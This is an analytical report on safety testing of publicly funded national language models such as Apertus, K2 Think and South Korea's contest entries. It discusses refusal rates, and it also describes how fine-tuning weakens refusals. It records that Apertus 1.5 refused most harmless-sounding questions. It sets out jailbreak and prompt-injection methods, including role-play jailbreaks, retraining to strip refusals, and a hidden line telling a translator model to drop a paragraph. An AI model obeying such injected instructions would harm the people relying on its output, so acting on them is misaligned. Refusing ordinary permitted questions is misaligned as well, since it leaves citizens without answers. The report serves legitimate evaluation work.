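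This is a strong test because the team knew exactly what text the model was trained on and how often. It also exposed a weakness in the method. Of 10,672 planted passages, the model reproduced 22 closely (a score of at least 0.7). All came from famous texts, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which also appear on many websites with different line breaks. These change which tokens the method skips, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. Reproducing famous texts doesn't harm anyone's privacy, but the model could reproduce personal details in the same way if many websites have copied them in slightly different layouts.

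### Bias, toxicity and languages

The team used three English benchmarks for bias and toxicity. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, Apertus-70B scored 67.4%, similar to other fully open models but below the best open-weight ones. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises implied hatred, it scored 70.3%, while every open-weight model in the comparison scored at least 84%. The smaller Apertus did better, at 80.2%. RealToxicityPrompts measures how often a model produces toxic text when asked to continue a passage. On a 10% sample of the prompts, both sizes of Apertus did so 0.2% of the time, but most of the other models also scored below 2%, so the test does little to separate them.

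The multilingual evidence is more limited. LinguaSafe covers five kinds of harm in 12 languages, including Arabic and Vietnamese, but none of Switzerland's national languages (German, French, Italian and Romansh). Apertus-70B scored between 38 and 58 on its severity-weighted scale, where lower is better. Scores varied more by type of harm than by language, ranging from 38 to 44 for crime and from 50 to 58 for fairness.

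These scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. LinguaSafe had not reported scores for other models on the same scale, so there is nothing to compare them with directly. And according to the instructions reproduced in the technical report, the model's task is to pick out the unsafe prompts from a list, but a model may recognise a dangerous request and still answer it.

### Manual tests of high-risk uses

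The team also tested the finished models by hand. To test knowledge of weapons, they first removed the model's refusals. It named some worrying ingredients, but its instructions were never complete or specific enough to be more useful than other easily available sources. The team then described procedures that experts know to be dangerous and asked the model what would happen. It gave general safety warnings but did not recognise any of the procedures as a way to make a weapon.

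Other tests used prompts based on harmful medical beliefs, such as a user asking how to take bleach for a virus. Apertus usually did not endorse these beliefs, but it was less reliable in languages with little training data. It consistently refused to provide information about private individuals, though it did worse when a name resembled a famous person's.

The team's main reassurance about disinformation in smaller languages was that common AI-text detectors could identify the model's output. This is weak because few people run a detector on a post before believing it. The team also noticed telltale errors in the smallest languages, which are more useful than detectors because an ordinary reader can spot them.

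Hernández-Cano and colleagues found nothing they thought should delay the release. They describe the results in words, without failure rates, so readers can't work out how rare a failure would have to be for the tests to miss it. The weapons test is still more informative than a refusal benchmark, because it examines what the model could give an attacker who had removed its refusals.

### HarmBench scores for public models

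HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests in eight categories, including chemical weapons, cybercrime, harassment and copyright. The Apertus team used two versions, one in which the tester makes each request directly and one in which the tester places it inside a human-written jailbreak, such as a story in which the model plays a character with no rules. Another AI model judges whether each answer fulfils the request. The score is the attack success rate, so a lower score indicates a safer model.

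The technical report gives scores for several other national or regional models, most of them built largely with public money. The table also shows their results on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions (higher is better).

| Model | Main public backing | HarmBench, combined | Direct requests | Human jailbreaks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | EU research and supercomputing programmes | 6.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 62.8 |
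| ALLaM-7B | Saudi government data and AI authority | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 65.4 |
| Salamandra-7B | Spanish government and EU funds | 14.5 | 10.3 | 15.4 | 33.6 |
| K2-Chat | State-backed university in Abu Dhabi, with private partners | 24.1 | 15.3 | 25.9 | 48.4 |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss federal institutes and supercomputing centre | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 | 75.2 |
| Minerva-7B | Italian research programme with EU funds | 33.9 | 23.8 | 35.9 | 19.4 |
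| Apertus-8B | As for Apertus-70B | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 | 71.7 |
| Teuken-7B | German economy ministry | 45.3 | 53.3 | 43.7 | 31.6 |

K2-Chat is the least certain case, because the split between public and private money is unclear.

Apertus looks poor in the combined column, which gives jailbreaks about five times the weight of direct requests. Apertus-70B's combined score is one sixth of its direct-request score (10.3) plus five sixths of its jailbreak score (36.2). On direct requests alone, it equals Salamandra and beats K2-Chat. A ministry worried about careless users would rank these models differently from one worried about people who look up jailbreaks online. These scores don't show how the models behave in Arabic, Spanish or German, because the team ran HarmBench only in English.

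A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out harmful requests. Jailbreaks are meant to make a model comply more often, but Teuken complied with 53.3% of direct requests and only 43.7% of jailbreaks. It may have lost track of the longer instructions, since its score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, is among the lowest in the comparison. That protection disappears as developers improve a model. Weak models can also have high attack success rates. Minerva is the worst at following instructions and still has one of the higher rates.

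EuroLLM and ALLaM may also have low scores because they refuse too much, rather than because they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a program that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero. To find out, a tester would have to give the models harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process, and count the refusals.

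### The decision not to pursue jailbreak resistance

Apertus does badly on jailbreaks partly because its developers chose to leave that defence to guardrails added by whoever runs the model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that "we do not pursue jailbreak resistance". Their main reason is that anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so hardening it against jailbreaks would not stop a determined attacker. They add that making a model more cautious tends to make it less useful.

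The main argument is sound when attackers control the model file, and it justifies testing for dangerous knowledge with the refusals removed, as the team did. Retraining a large model takes skill and hardware, but only one person has to do it and publish the result.

The argument that retraining makes jailbreak resistance pointless is much less convincing when applied to people who use the model through a website. They can't retrain it, but they can paste in a jailbreak from an online forum. The argument would also make it pointless to train the model to refuse direct requests, because retraining removes those refusals too. The team trained them anyway, presumably because most users never alter the model. Jailbreak resistance would also protect services that host the model for these users.

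The argument is weakest for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Someone could submit a document with a hidden line telling the model to leave out a paragraph. This attacker would have no access to the model file, and the canton would not want to remove the model's defences.

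Relying on guardrails for defence is therefore reasonable only if the people who run Apertus install them. According to the technical report, Apertus needs more alignment and testing for each use before anyone deploys it, but the licence doesn't require guardrails.

### "99% secure" describes the guarded system

On the day of the release, the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI published results from testing the model with and without guardrails. Its article, *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?*, reports that the model rejected at most 21.2% of jailbreak and prompt injection attacks without guardrails and up to 99% with them. Quality of service, which measures how the guardrails affect normal queries, was 98.4%. In the subtitle, the company calls the model "99% secure with guardrails in place".

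If 98.4% is the share of ordinary queries that the guardrail lets through, the results look like this:

| For every 10,000 messages of each kind | Bare model | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | At least 7,880 | At best 100 |
| Ordinary queries that the guardrail blocks | None | 160 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the guardrail. To reduce successful attacks from 78.8% to 1%, it has to stop about 98.7% of the attacks that would succeed against the model alone. If it works equally well on all attacks, it would also stop 98.7% of attacks on a model that followed every instruction. On that assumption, Apertus itself contributes only 0.3 percentage points of the 99% of attacks blocked. Anyone who downloads the model and runs it without the guardrail gets the results in the first column of the table.

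The small share of ordinary queries that the system blocks also matters more in everyday use than in a test. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, then out of 100,000 messages the system would reject 99 attacks and miss one, but it would also block about 1,600 ordinary queries. A public service could accept that for a library chatbot, but perhaps not for an emergency helpline.

The 99% figure is uncertain. LatticeFlow AI tried about a dozen guardrails and reported "up to" 99%, and choosing the best performer on one set of attacks inflates the result. The method description doesn't give the number of attacks. If one of 100 attacks succeeded, the true attack success rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. If ten of 1,000 succeeded, the upper limit would be about 1.7%.

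The results also depend on which attacks testers use. Human jailbreaks succeeded 36.2% of the time against Apertus-70B on HarmBench, while at least 78.8% of LatticeFlow AI's attacks succeeded against the bare model. Neither figure measures the model's general level of security.

LatticeFlow AI calls its test the first independent evaluation of the model, but the company had reasons to want a good result. It is a spin-off of ETH Zurich, which helped build Apertus, and it sells AI assessments. The article ends by inviting companies to ask how they can deploy such models securely. Still, the 21.2% is more credible than the 99%, because a company trying only to flatter Apertus would hardly have published the lower figure.

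LatticeFlow AI also says that the developers tried to stop the model from learning dangerous things. That claim overstates what the training data filters did. They targeted personal data, hateful or abusive text, and content whose owners had opted out, but none of them specifically removed information about weapons or hacking.

### Apertus 1.5: images, audio and tools

The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, in the same two sizes. It can understand images and audio and is better at using tools (outside programs that a model can call). The official announcement describes it as "trustworthy, transparent AI" but mentions no safety tests. On the day of release, Public AI offered the smaller version as an online chat with no login (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). The full technical report followed in October.

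*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on HarmBench. The combined attack success rate fell from 35.2% to 26.5% for the smaller model and from 31.9% to 29.1% for the larger one. The smaller model now complies with 1.3% of direct requests, down from 16.2%, but human jailbreaks still work 31.5% of the time.

Part of this gain may come from general caution. On a set of mostly harmless questions that sound dangerous, the smaller model refused 3.6% after the first stage of chat training and 81.5% after the last. The larger model's refusals rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues warn that some of these questions deserve a refusal, so the figures show a trend rather than a true error rate. Still, many citizens with legitimate questions about medicines or crime would probably get no answer.

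The results for bias and toxicity are mixed. The larger model's BBQ score rose from 68.6% to 80.5%, and both sizes improved on ToxiGen. These gains are less persuasive because the team consulted both benchmarks while adjusting the models. The 2025 report also gave the first 8-billion-parameter model a ToxiGen score of 80.2%, but the 2026 report gives it 70.4%, so the new score of 81.8% is either a large improvement or almost none. On PolyGloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual test that the team did not use for adjustments, the rate of toxic text rose from 4.7% to 7.9% for the smaller model and from 3.7% to 7.0% for the larger one.

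Each new ability gives attackers another way to manipulate the models, and the team tested some of these more than others. In a benchmark of attacks that use images, 38.0% succeeded against the smaller model and 28.5% against the larger one, compared with 18.0% against Google's Gemma 4 12B and 52.1% against EuroVLM-9B, a European model. In manual tests, the new models did not follow instructions hidden inside images, including white text on a white background. The safety section contains no equivalent test for speech. The team checked whether the models call the right tool in a single exchange, but not how they behave over several turns, when a malicious web page or email could influence their next action. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design this version for such tasks.

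The strongest new evidence comes from testing before the release. The team ran manual tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and the results could block publication. To test for malicious uses, the team also removed the refusals from copies of the models. These copies produced realistic-looking weapon recipes, but none was sufficient on its own or added to what is already on the web. The unaltered models consistently warned users about harmful health advice except in Serbian, which is widely spoken in Switzerland. The team still released the models, judging them better than other common open-weight models.

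Three outside bodies also had early access. Spiez Laboratory, the government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, examined weapons risks, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk. Orange Cyberdefense, a private company, found that the models were of limited use for hacking and well behind other common open-weight models. This is close to the independent pre-release evaluation that India's funded models lack, although two of the three testers belong to the same federal government that backs Apertus. The public has only the developers' brief account of the findings. The team withholds its manual test criteria because they could help criminals, and it provides the full report of these tests only on request.

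A separate trial by 15 organisations, a month before the release, shows why outside testing is useful. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger model sometimes kept generating text after calling a tool and made up the tool's answer. OnPrem.ai traced this to a faulty setting and confirmed the fix before the launch.

Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they only partly tested responses to suicide and self-harm, did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice, and ran out of time to add a benchmark on how people relate to AI companions. They report that, on a test of short factual questions, the larger model gave false answers to 59.6%, up from 54.0% for its predecessor. A public office that used it to answer questions without checking a reliable source would mislead many citizens.

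Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited ability, more than its training to refuse. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or hack computers, the larger model scored 56.7%. The first version scored 54.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 57.1%. Guessing would score 25%. Answering such questions is much easier than building a weapon, so these scores don't contradict the manual tests. But Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, promises in the official announcement that "with every release, this foundation becomes more capable". As that happens, limited ability will provide less protection, and the results of weapons and hacking tests on one version may not hold for the next.

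## Outside tests of national models: the Seoul study and K2 Think

Most of the safety evidence on Apertus comes from its developers or from organisations close to them. In October 2025, Chae, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University published an outside comparison of models from several countries, *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*. They asked whether national models understand their own countries better than foreign models do, and whether they are safe. They believe theirs is the first cross-national study of this kind.

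### How the team chose and tested the models

Chae and colleagues found no agreed definition of a "sovereign" language model, so they derived one from policy reports, industry memos, interviews and government programmes. Under their definition, domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically with public funding or in line with a national AI plan. The training data reflect the country's languages, culture and values, and the developers present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models. Public funding is typical but not required, so a purely commercial model can qualify.

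The main comparison covered eight national models from France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden, plus two American models for reference, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama3-8B.

The team first tested cultural knowledge with 787 multiple-choice questions in six languages, taken mostly from citizenship tests and school and civil service exams. Alibaba's larger model came first in Chinese, but GPT-4o beat the Korean company Naver's model in Korean by about 16 percentage points. Two of the national models, one Thai and one Nordic, are adaptations of Llama 3. Both scored slightly lower than Llama3-8B in the language they were made for (45.8% against 47.1% in Thai, and 61.4% against 62.4% in Norwegian). However, the study's two Thai raters found the Thai model's writing much more fluent.

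For the safety test, the team left out GPT-4o and Naver's model and added a larger version of Llama 3, which made nine models. They chose ten harmful requests, two on each of five topics: crime, exploitation or abuse, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They put each request to the models directly, then inserted it into 75 jailbreak templates from a tool called GPTFuzzer. The jailbreak prompts produced 750 outputs per model.

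| Model | Developer | Harmful outputs from 10 direct requests | Attack success rate over 750 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Meta (US) | 1 | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Meta (US) | 0 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba (China) | 0 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX (Thailand) | 1 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG (South Korea) | 1 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral (France) | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba (China) | 0 | 61.5% |
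| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden (Sweden) | 5 | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral (France) | 2 | 73.6% |

Chae and colleagues contrast Llama3-8B's failure rate of 15.6% with a range of 32.2% to 73.6% for models from smaller companies that are strong mainly in their home countries. But the models at the two ends of that range come from Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, and Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, and neither fits that description. Chae and colleagues also write that the Thai and Nordic models failed about two to three times as often as Llama3-8B, but by their own counts the Thai model failed 2.2 times as often and the Nordic model 4.5 times as often.

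Larger models were not reliably safer. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model failed almost twice as often as its 7-billion-parameter one, while Meta's larger and smaller models failed at nearly the same rate.

### How later training can weaken refusals

Chae and colleagues attribute the Thai and Nordic results to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. They argue that fine-tuning a model for local use without rigorous safety work can make it easier to attack.

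Developers usually teach a model to refuse near the end of its training, by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding it for similar answers. The model stores what it learns in the same parameters that handle grammar and facts. If another developer then trains it on Thai news articles, the training changes those parameters so that the model predicts Thai news better. This training doesn't test whether the model still refuses to help build a bomb, so a change that improves its Thai can also make it less likely to refuse.

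Experiments support this explanation in general. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which Chae and colleagues cite, found that even harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful ones do. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats this weakening as a structural property of fine-tuning, because harmless text can cause damaging changes to the parameters.

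Refusals may also be weak in the local language from the start. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common safety training method. In that research, the training reduced harmful outputs by about 45% in languages with plenty of training text, but by only about 20% in languages with little.

More training in the local language could make a model safer for the people it is meant to serve. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that further training on multilingual text, including text in languages with little data, partly narrowed the safety gap between languages. Fine-tuning alone on examples in those low-data languages did not help. This suggests that a model must handle a language reasonably well before safety training in it can work.

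### Whether the Thai and Nordic models lost their refusals

To show that local training removed a model's refusals, a tester has to compare the same model before and after that training. The Seoul study instead compared the Nordic model with Llama3-8B Instruct, the chat version that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The Nordic model is not derived from that version.

*AI-Sweden-Models/Llama-3-8B* (2024) describes how the Swedish team trained Meta's base model, which Meta had not yet trained to chat or refuse requests, for 30 days on 227 billion tokens of Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. According to AI Sweden's *Models & Resources*, the team then turned the result into a chatbot with only 12 hours of further training. The family tree in AI Sweden's *Llama-3-8B-instruct-q8-gguf*, the page for a compressed copy of the chatbot, also traces it back to Meta's model.

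The Nordic model therefore never had Meta's refusal behaviour and could not have lost it. Its 70.8% attack success rate and its compliance with half of the direct requests more likely reflect how little refusal training it received. AI Sweden tells organisations that use its models to add any guardrails they need.

Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues (2024), in *Llama-3-Typhoon-1.5X-8B-instruct*, explain that they made the Thai model by combining the parameters of an existing Thai chatbot with those of Meta's chat model, Llama3-8B Instruct. They wanted to join the first model's understanding of Thai with the second's "human alignment performance". They used a high share of the Thai chatbot's parameters in the upper layers, which they had found to matter most for accurate answers in Thai. The merged model may have kept Meta's refusals in a weakened form, which would fit its attack success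 rate of 34.0%. That would be different from losing refusals through training on Thai text. The model's public description reports scores for exams, conversation and following instructions, but none for safety.

Fine-tuning also can't explain the high rates of the Chinese and French models. Their developers trained them independently of Meta, so there was no refusal training from Meta for fine-tuning to weaken.

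A better experiment would start with a chat model that refuses reliably, then train one copy on local text and another on the same amount of English text. Running the same attacks on all three versions would separate the effect of the new language from the effect of further training in general.

### Keeping refusals through local training

Developers can preserve a model's refusals by mixing safety examples into the new training data, or by penalising large changes to the parameters that its earlier behaviour depends on. Both methods come from continual learning, the field of research on how to stop models from forgetting skills. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applies this research to safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* treats keeping refusals as a separate problem from keeping skills, and proposes selecting training examples according to the changes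 they would cause in the model.

*BYOL* (2026), which presents a method for adding languages to existing models, reports that merging helps to preserve a model's behaviour on bias and toxicity tests. But it warns that merging is unlikely to guarantee safety in many languages. It recommends separate guardrails for individual languages or small language families, and safety data that local communities help to write.

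Developers should rerun the same safety tests after each stage of training, in English and in the local language, whatever method they use. The original model's safety scores cannot replace these tests because the adapted model has different parameters.

### What ten requests and one attack tool can support

The evidence is weaker than 750 outputs per model would suggest, because 75 wordings of the same request are not independent trials. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 8.4, and the 750 outputs provide about as much information as 89 independent ones. The 18.4-point gap between the Thai model and Llama3-8B then has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the margin rises to about 21 points, and the gap could be due to chance. The Nordic model's gap of 55.2 points is too large to be due to chance at either correlation.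 Every model received the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might give narrower margins, but the paper reports only totals.

The ten direct requests provide even less evidence. A model that refused all of them could still fail on up to about 26% of similar requests, at 95% confidence.

GPTFuzzer's templates are public, so a developer could have trained its model to resist them without making it resistant to other attacks. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking might have been different with attacks over several turns, other red-teaming methods or models with access to tools. Their appendix lists the requests in English, so the results don't show how the Thai model responds to an attacker who writes in Thai.

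The paper also doesn't explain who or what decided that an output was harmful. One of the five topics, accounting for 150 of each model's 750 outputs, is sensitive history, where developers can reasonably disagree about what a model should write.

The study also says little about public funding. Companies developed eight of the nine models in the safety test, and the paper identifies no public money behind those eight. The ninth is AI Sweden's. Its developers did the 12 hours of chat training on a supercomputer they could use through an EU-funded project, but the month of language training ran on a Dell supercomputer in Texas.

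Some conclusions hold despite these objections. Ready-made attacks succeeded more than half the time against four of the seven national models in the safety test, so a national label is no evidence of safety. The Nordic result also shows that a model can share Llama 3's design and name and still be far easier to break than Meta's own chat version.

The study doesn't show that national models are less safe as a group. The only other models the team attacked came from Meta, so the results may reflect Meta's safety training more than the national projects. The models are also old, since the team ran its main experiments before December 2024. The Apertus team later ran a HarmBench comparison, using different attacks on mostly public models, and found success rates from 6.0% to 45.3%, too wide a range to judge those models as a group.

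### K2 Think's own safety scores

K2 Think is a newer model with a clearer link to a state. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi, released it on 9 September 2025 with the technology company G42. It is an open-weight model built for reasoning, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. MBZUAI (2025) promoted it as better than leading reasoning models 20 times its size.

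According to the technical report *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the developers started from a 32-billion-parameter base model made by Alibaba. They trained it on worked solutions and general chat, then rewarded it for correct answers to nearly 92,000 problems in subjects such as mathematics, code and science. The report describes no separate stage of safety training. A model trained this way could become much better at mathematics without becoming any better at refusing harmful requests.

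The team tested safety on 100 cases from each of 23 public benchmarks. The score is the share of cases in which the model behaved safely.

| Area | Benchmarks | Average score | Lowest score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying safe through a conversation | 3 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 7 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 10 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 3 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

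Cheng and colleagues call the overall score of 0.75 a solid baseline, but it is the average of the four areas, so good results can offset bad ones. The model scored 0.99 on one set of harmful questions and only 0.47 on requests for help with cyberattacks, so it behaved unsafely in about 53 of 100 cases. With a sample of this size, the true figure could be about ten points higher or lower.

The model also failed 44% of its HarmBench cases. Only one of the public models in the Apertus comparison did worse, although differences in sampling or grading could explain part of the gap.

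Cheng and colleagues deserve some credit for publishing these results. They admit weaknesses in cybersecurity, physical safety and resistance to indirect attacks, and promise to improve the public service. But outsiders would struggle to repeat the tests exactly, because the report doesn't explain how the team graded the answers. It also doesn't specify whether the scores are for the trained model alone or for the full system, in which other models plan each answer and choose the best of three attempts. The report gives no separate score for Arabic, the official language of the model's home country.

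### The reported bypass and the second version

A researcher at the security firm Adversa AI bypassed K2 Think's safeguards within hours of its release, according to Dataconomy's *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* (2025). SecurityWeek's *UAE's K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features* also relies on the firm's account and includes no reply from the developers.

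The bypass was predictable from the technical report, in which the model failed an average of 28% of cases across the developers' ten jailbreak benchmarks. If each of an attacker's attempts had a 28% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of ten would succeed about 96% of the time. The reported bypass shows that an outsider could defeat the safeguards quickly, but a single success doesn't give a failure rate that can be compared with those of other models.

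MBZUAI (2026) announced a second version, K2 Think V2, on 27 January 2026 and called it "fully sovereign". It has 70 billion parameters and uses the university's own base model instead of Alibaba's. MBZUAI's model card, *K2 Think V2*, includes a section on safety evaluation. The 2025 scores don't apply to this version because both the base model and the training have changed. They still apply to any copies of the first version that remain in use.

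## South Korea's national model contest, where safety is one part of the score

South Korea's government, unlike India's, tests the models it pays for, because it runs its national AI programme as a contest. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams of companies and research bodies, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. It set aside about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, training data and research staff, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project*. Each team was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry planned to drop one team every six months until two were left.

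### What counted in January 2026

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Each team received a mark out of 100, and LG came first with 90.2, against an average of 79.7. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports how the marks were made up:

| Part of the score | Points | What it covered | LG's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State benchmark | 10 | Mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability, safety | 9.2 |
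| Common international benchmarks | 20 | 13 widely used tests | 14.4 |
| Benchmarks specific to each team | 10 | Tests agreed with the team | 10 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | Development process, technical ability, originality | 31.6 |
| 49 specialist users | 25 | Usefulness and cost of services built on the model | 25 |

The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, ran the state benchmark, the only part of the scoring scheme that mentions safety. The benchmark covered five fields and was worth 10 points out of 100, so safety was worth 2 points if the fields counted equally. LG's lead over the average team in the user ratings alone was 4.2 points, about twice the likely value of safety.

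A good result on the state benchmark is also weak evidence that a model is safe. LG and SK Telecom shared the top score of 9.2 out of 10. If the parts of the benchmark were weighted equally, a model could have scored only 60% on safety and still tied for first, with full marks on everything else.

The contest awarded no separate points for security. Some teams trained their models on chips provided by SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, two of their competitors, so it would have been reasonable to check who could access the model files and training data.

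### Originality was pass or fail

Naver Cloud's team lost its place because its entry failed the originality requirement, under which each team had to design its model and train it from scratch. Naver had used open-source encoders, the components that convert video and sound into a form the model can process, and had left their trained parameters unchanged. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the open-source ones played a small role. The ministry still rejected the entry, and Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the originality requirement overrode even a high score.

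The ministry also eliminated NC AI's team, although it had planned to cut only one team. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) translates a briefing in which the ministry confirmed that every team except Naver's had met the originality requirement, so NC AI's team was most likely cut for a low total score.

The ministry therefore required originality but only awarded points for safety, so a team with an unsafe model could make up the lost points with better mathematics or a cheaper service. A minimum safety result would have prevented this. For example, the ministry could have required each model to pass a Korean version of the 299-request test for a 1% failure rate.

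In the government's originality check, the ten experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs. With the same access, a safety tester could find out what refusal training a model had received and at which stage.

### The second round, August 2026

In February 2026 the ministry gave the vacant place to a team led by the startup Motif Technologies. The second evaluation followed in August, and this time Motif went out, while LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. The ministry published the best and the average score for each part, which 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, sets out:

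| Part of the score | Points | Best score | Average of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| International index (AAII) | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 |
| State benchmark | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 |

The state benchmark's maximum score rose from 10 to 15 points, but the benchmark now covered seven fields: mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. With equal weights, safety was worth 2.1 points, almost the same as before. After the first round, critics had asked for stricter originality checks and more emphasis on usefulness, and the ministry deliberately raised the experts' marks for a model's wider impact from 10 points to 15.

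The international index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds little on safety. It combines nine tests of skills such as coding, physics and using a bank's software (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*). The one closest to a safety test measures factual knowledge and hallucination, which is when a model presents invented information as fact.

Even 2 points could have mattered in such a close contest. SK Telecom finished with 70.6 and Upstage with 69.9, according to *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026). The averages in the table add up to 68.8, which puts last-placed Motif between about 65 and 67.4. But safety can only affect the ranking if the models get different safety scores, and the state benchmark barely separated them. Since the best score was 13.4 and the average 13.05, the worst cannot have been much below 12. All seven fields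 together therefore separated the best and worst teams by about 1.4 points at most, while the user ratings separated them by 5.

The similar scores could mean that all four models are about equally safe, or that the test was too easy, as with most of the refusal datasets in HELM Safety. To tell which, an outsider would need each model's safety results, the questions and the grading rule. In its breakdown, the ministry gives only a combined figure for seven fields and names only the team that came first.

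Officials said they had limited disclosure to protect the companies from harm. Motif, which had scored 47 on the international index, well ahead of Upstage's 37, formally objected to its elimination and asked for detailed scores and criteria, as Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry defended its weights, and by November the same three teams were still preparing for the final.

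LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 was the model praised for safety. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* calls it strong in reliability and safety, citing its rank of ninth in the world on a measure of avoiding hallucination. The experts also rated LG well on managing risks, so safety may have earned some points outside the state benchmark, though it had no fixed share of the experts' 35 points. A public service benefits from a model that avoids inventing facts, but that skill is different from refusing to help a criminal. Neither the hallucination ranking nor the combined state score shows whether K-EXAONE 2.0 resists jailbreaks better than Exaone3, the older and much smaller LG model that Chae and colleagues attacked.

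The final evaluation is due in February 2027. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that in September the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the evaluation, although the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the project would continue. SBS's *모두의 AI, KTX 예매 등 에이전트 서비스 추가…안전장치 강화* (2026) reports that on 26 November an official at the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which helps to run the contest, said the points for each part might change. The ministry could still give safety a larger share of the points or set a minimum score for it.

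### The Korean AI Safety Institute

The Korean AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, specialises in such tests. Its remit goes beyond benchmarking everyday harms. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need national attention: models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The institute also builds datasets and tools for others to use.

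By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, some of them for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It had not tested any before release, according to Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?*. South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving models before release, while state testers in the United States and Britain already had early access to some private models. The ministry did not answer when asked whether it would introduce such a channel.

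The ministry preferred to stress openness after release. It told Money Today that governments very rarely publish their evaluations of commercial models, and that South Korea was an exception because it had published the institute's results for Kanana, a model from the internet company Kakao. This overstates South Korea's openness compared with other governments. The same article describes a British state test of an OpenAI model with a published success rate, and the ministry cited only one published result, Kanana's, out of 42 evaluations.

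The institute's first evaluation covered Kanana Essence 1.5, a multimodal model (one that handles more than text), and used tools developed in South Korea, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*. Like India's home-made tests, such tools can catch local harms, but they make results harder to compare with those for foreign models unless the tester runs the same questions on several models and reports the results side by side. Searches found no scores or comparison models for this evaluation, so it can't be used as a baseline for the contest, which did not include Kanana.

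The ministry could get early access to the contest models without a new law. It lends each finalist about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth around 40 billion won over six months, and could lend them only to finalists that give the institute a copy of their model some weeks before release. The institute would need time to test the model and the right to publish what it finds.

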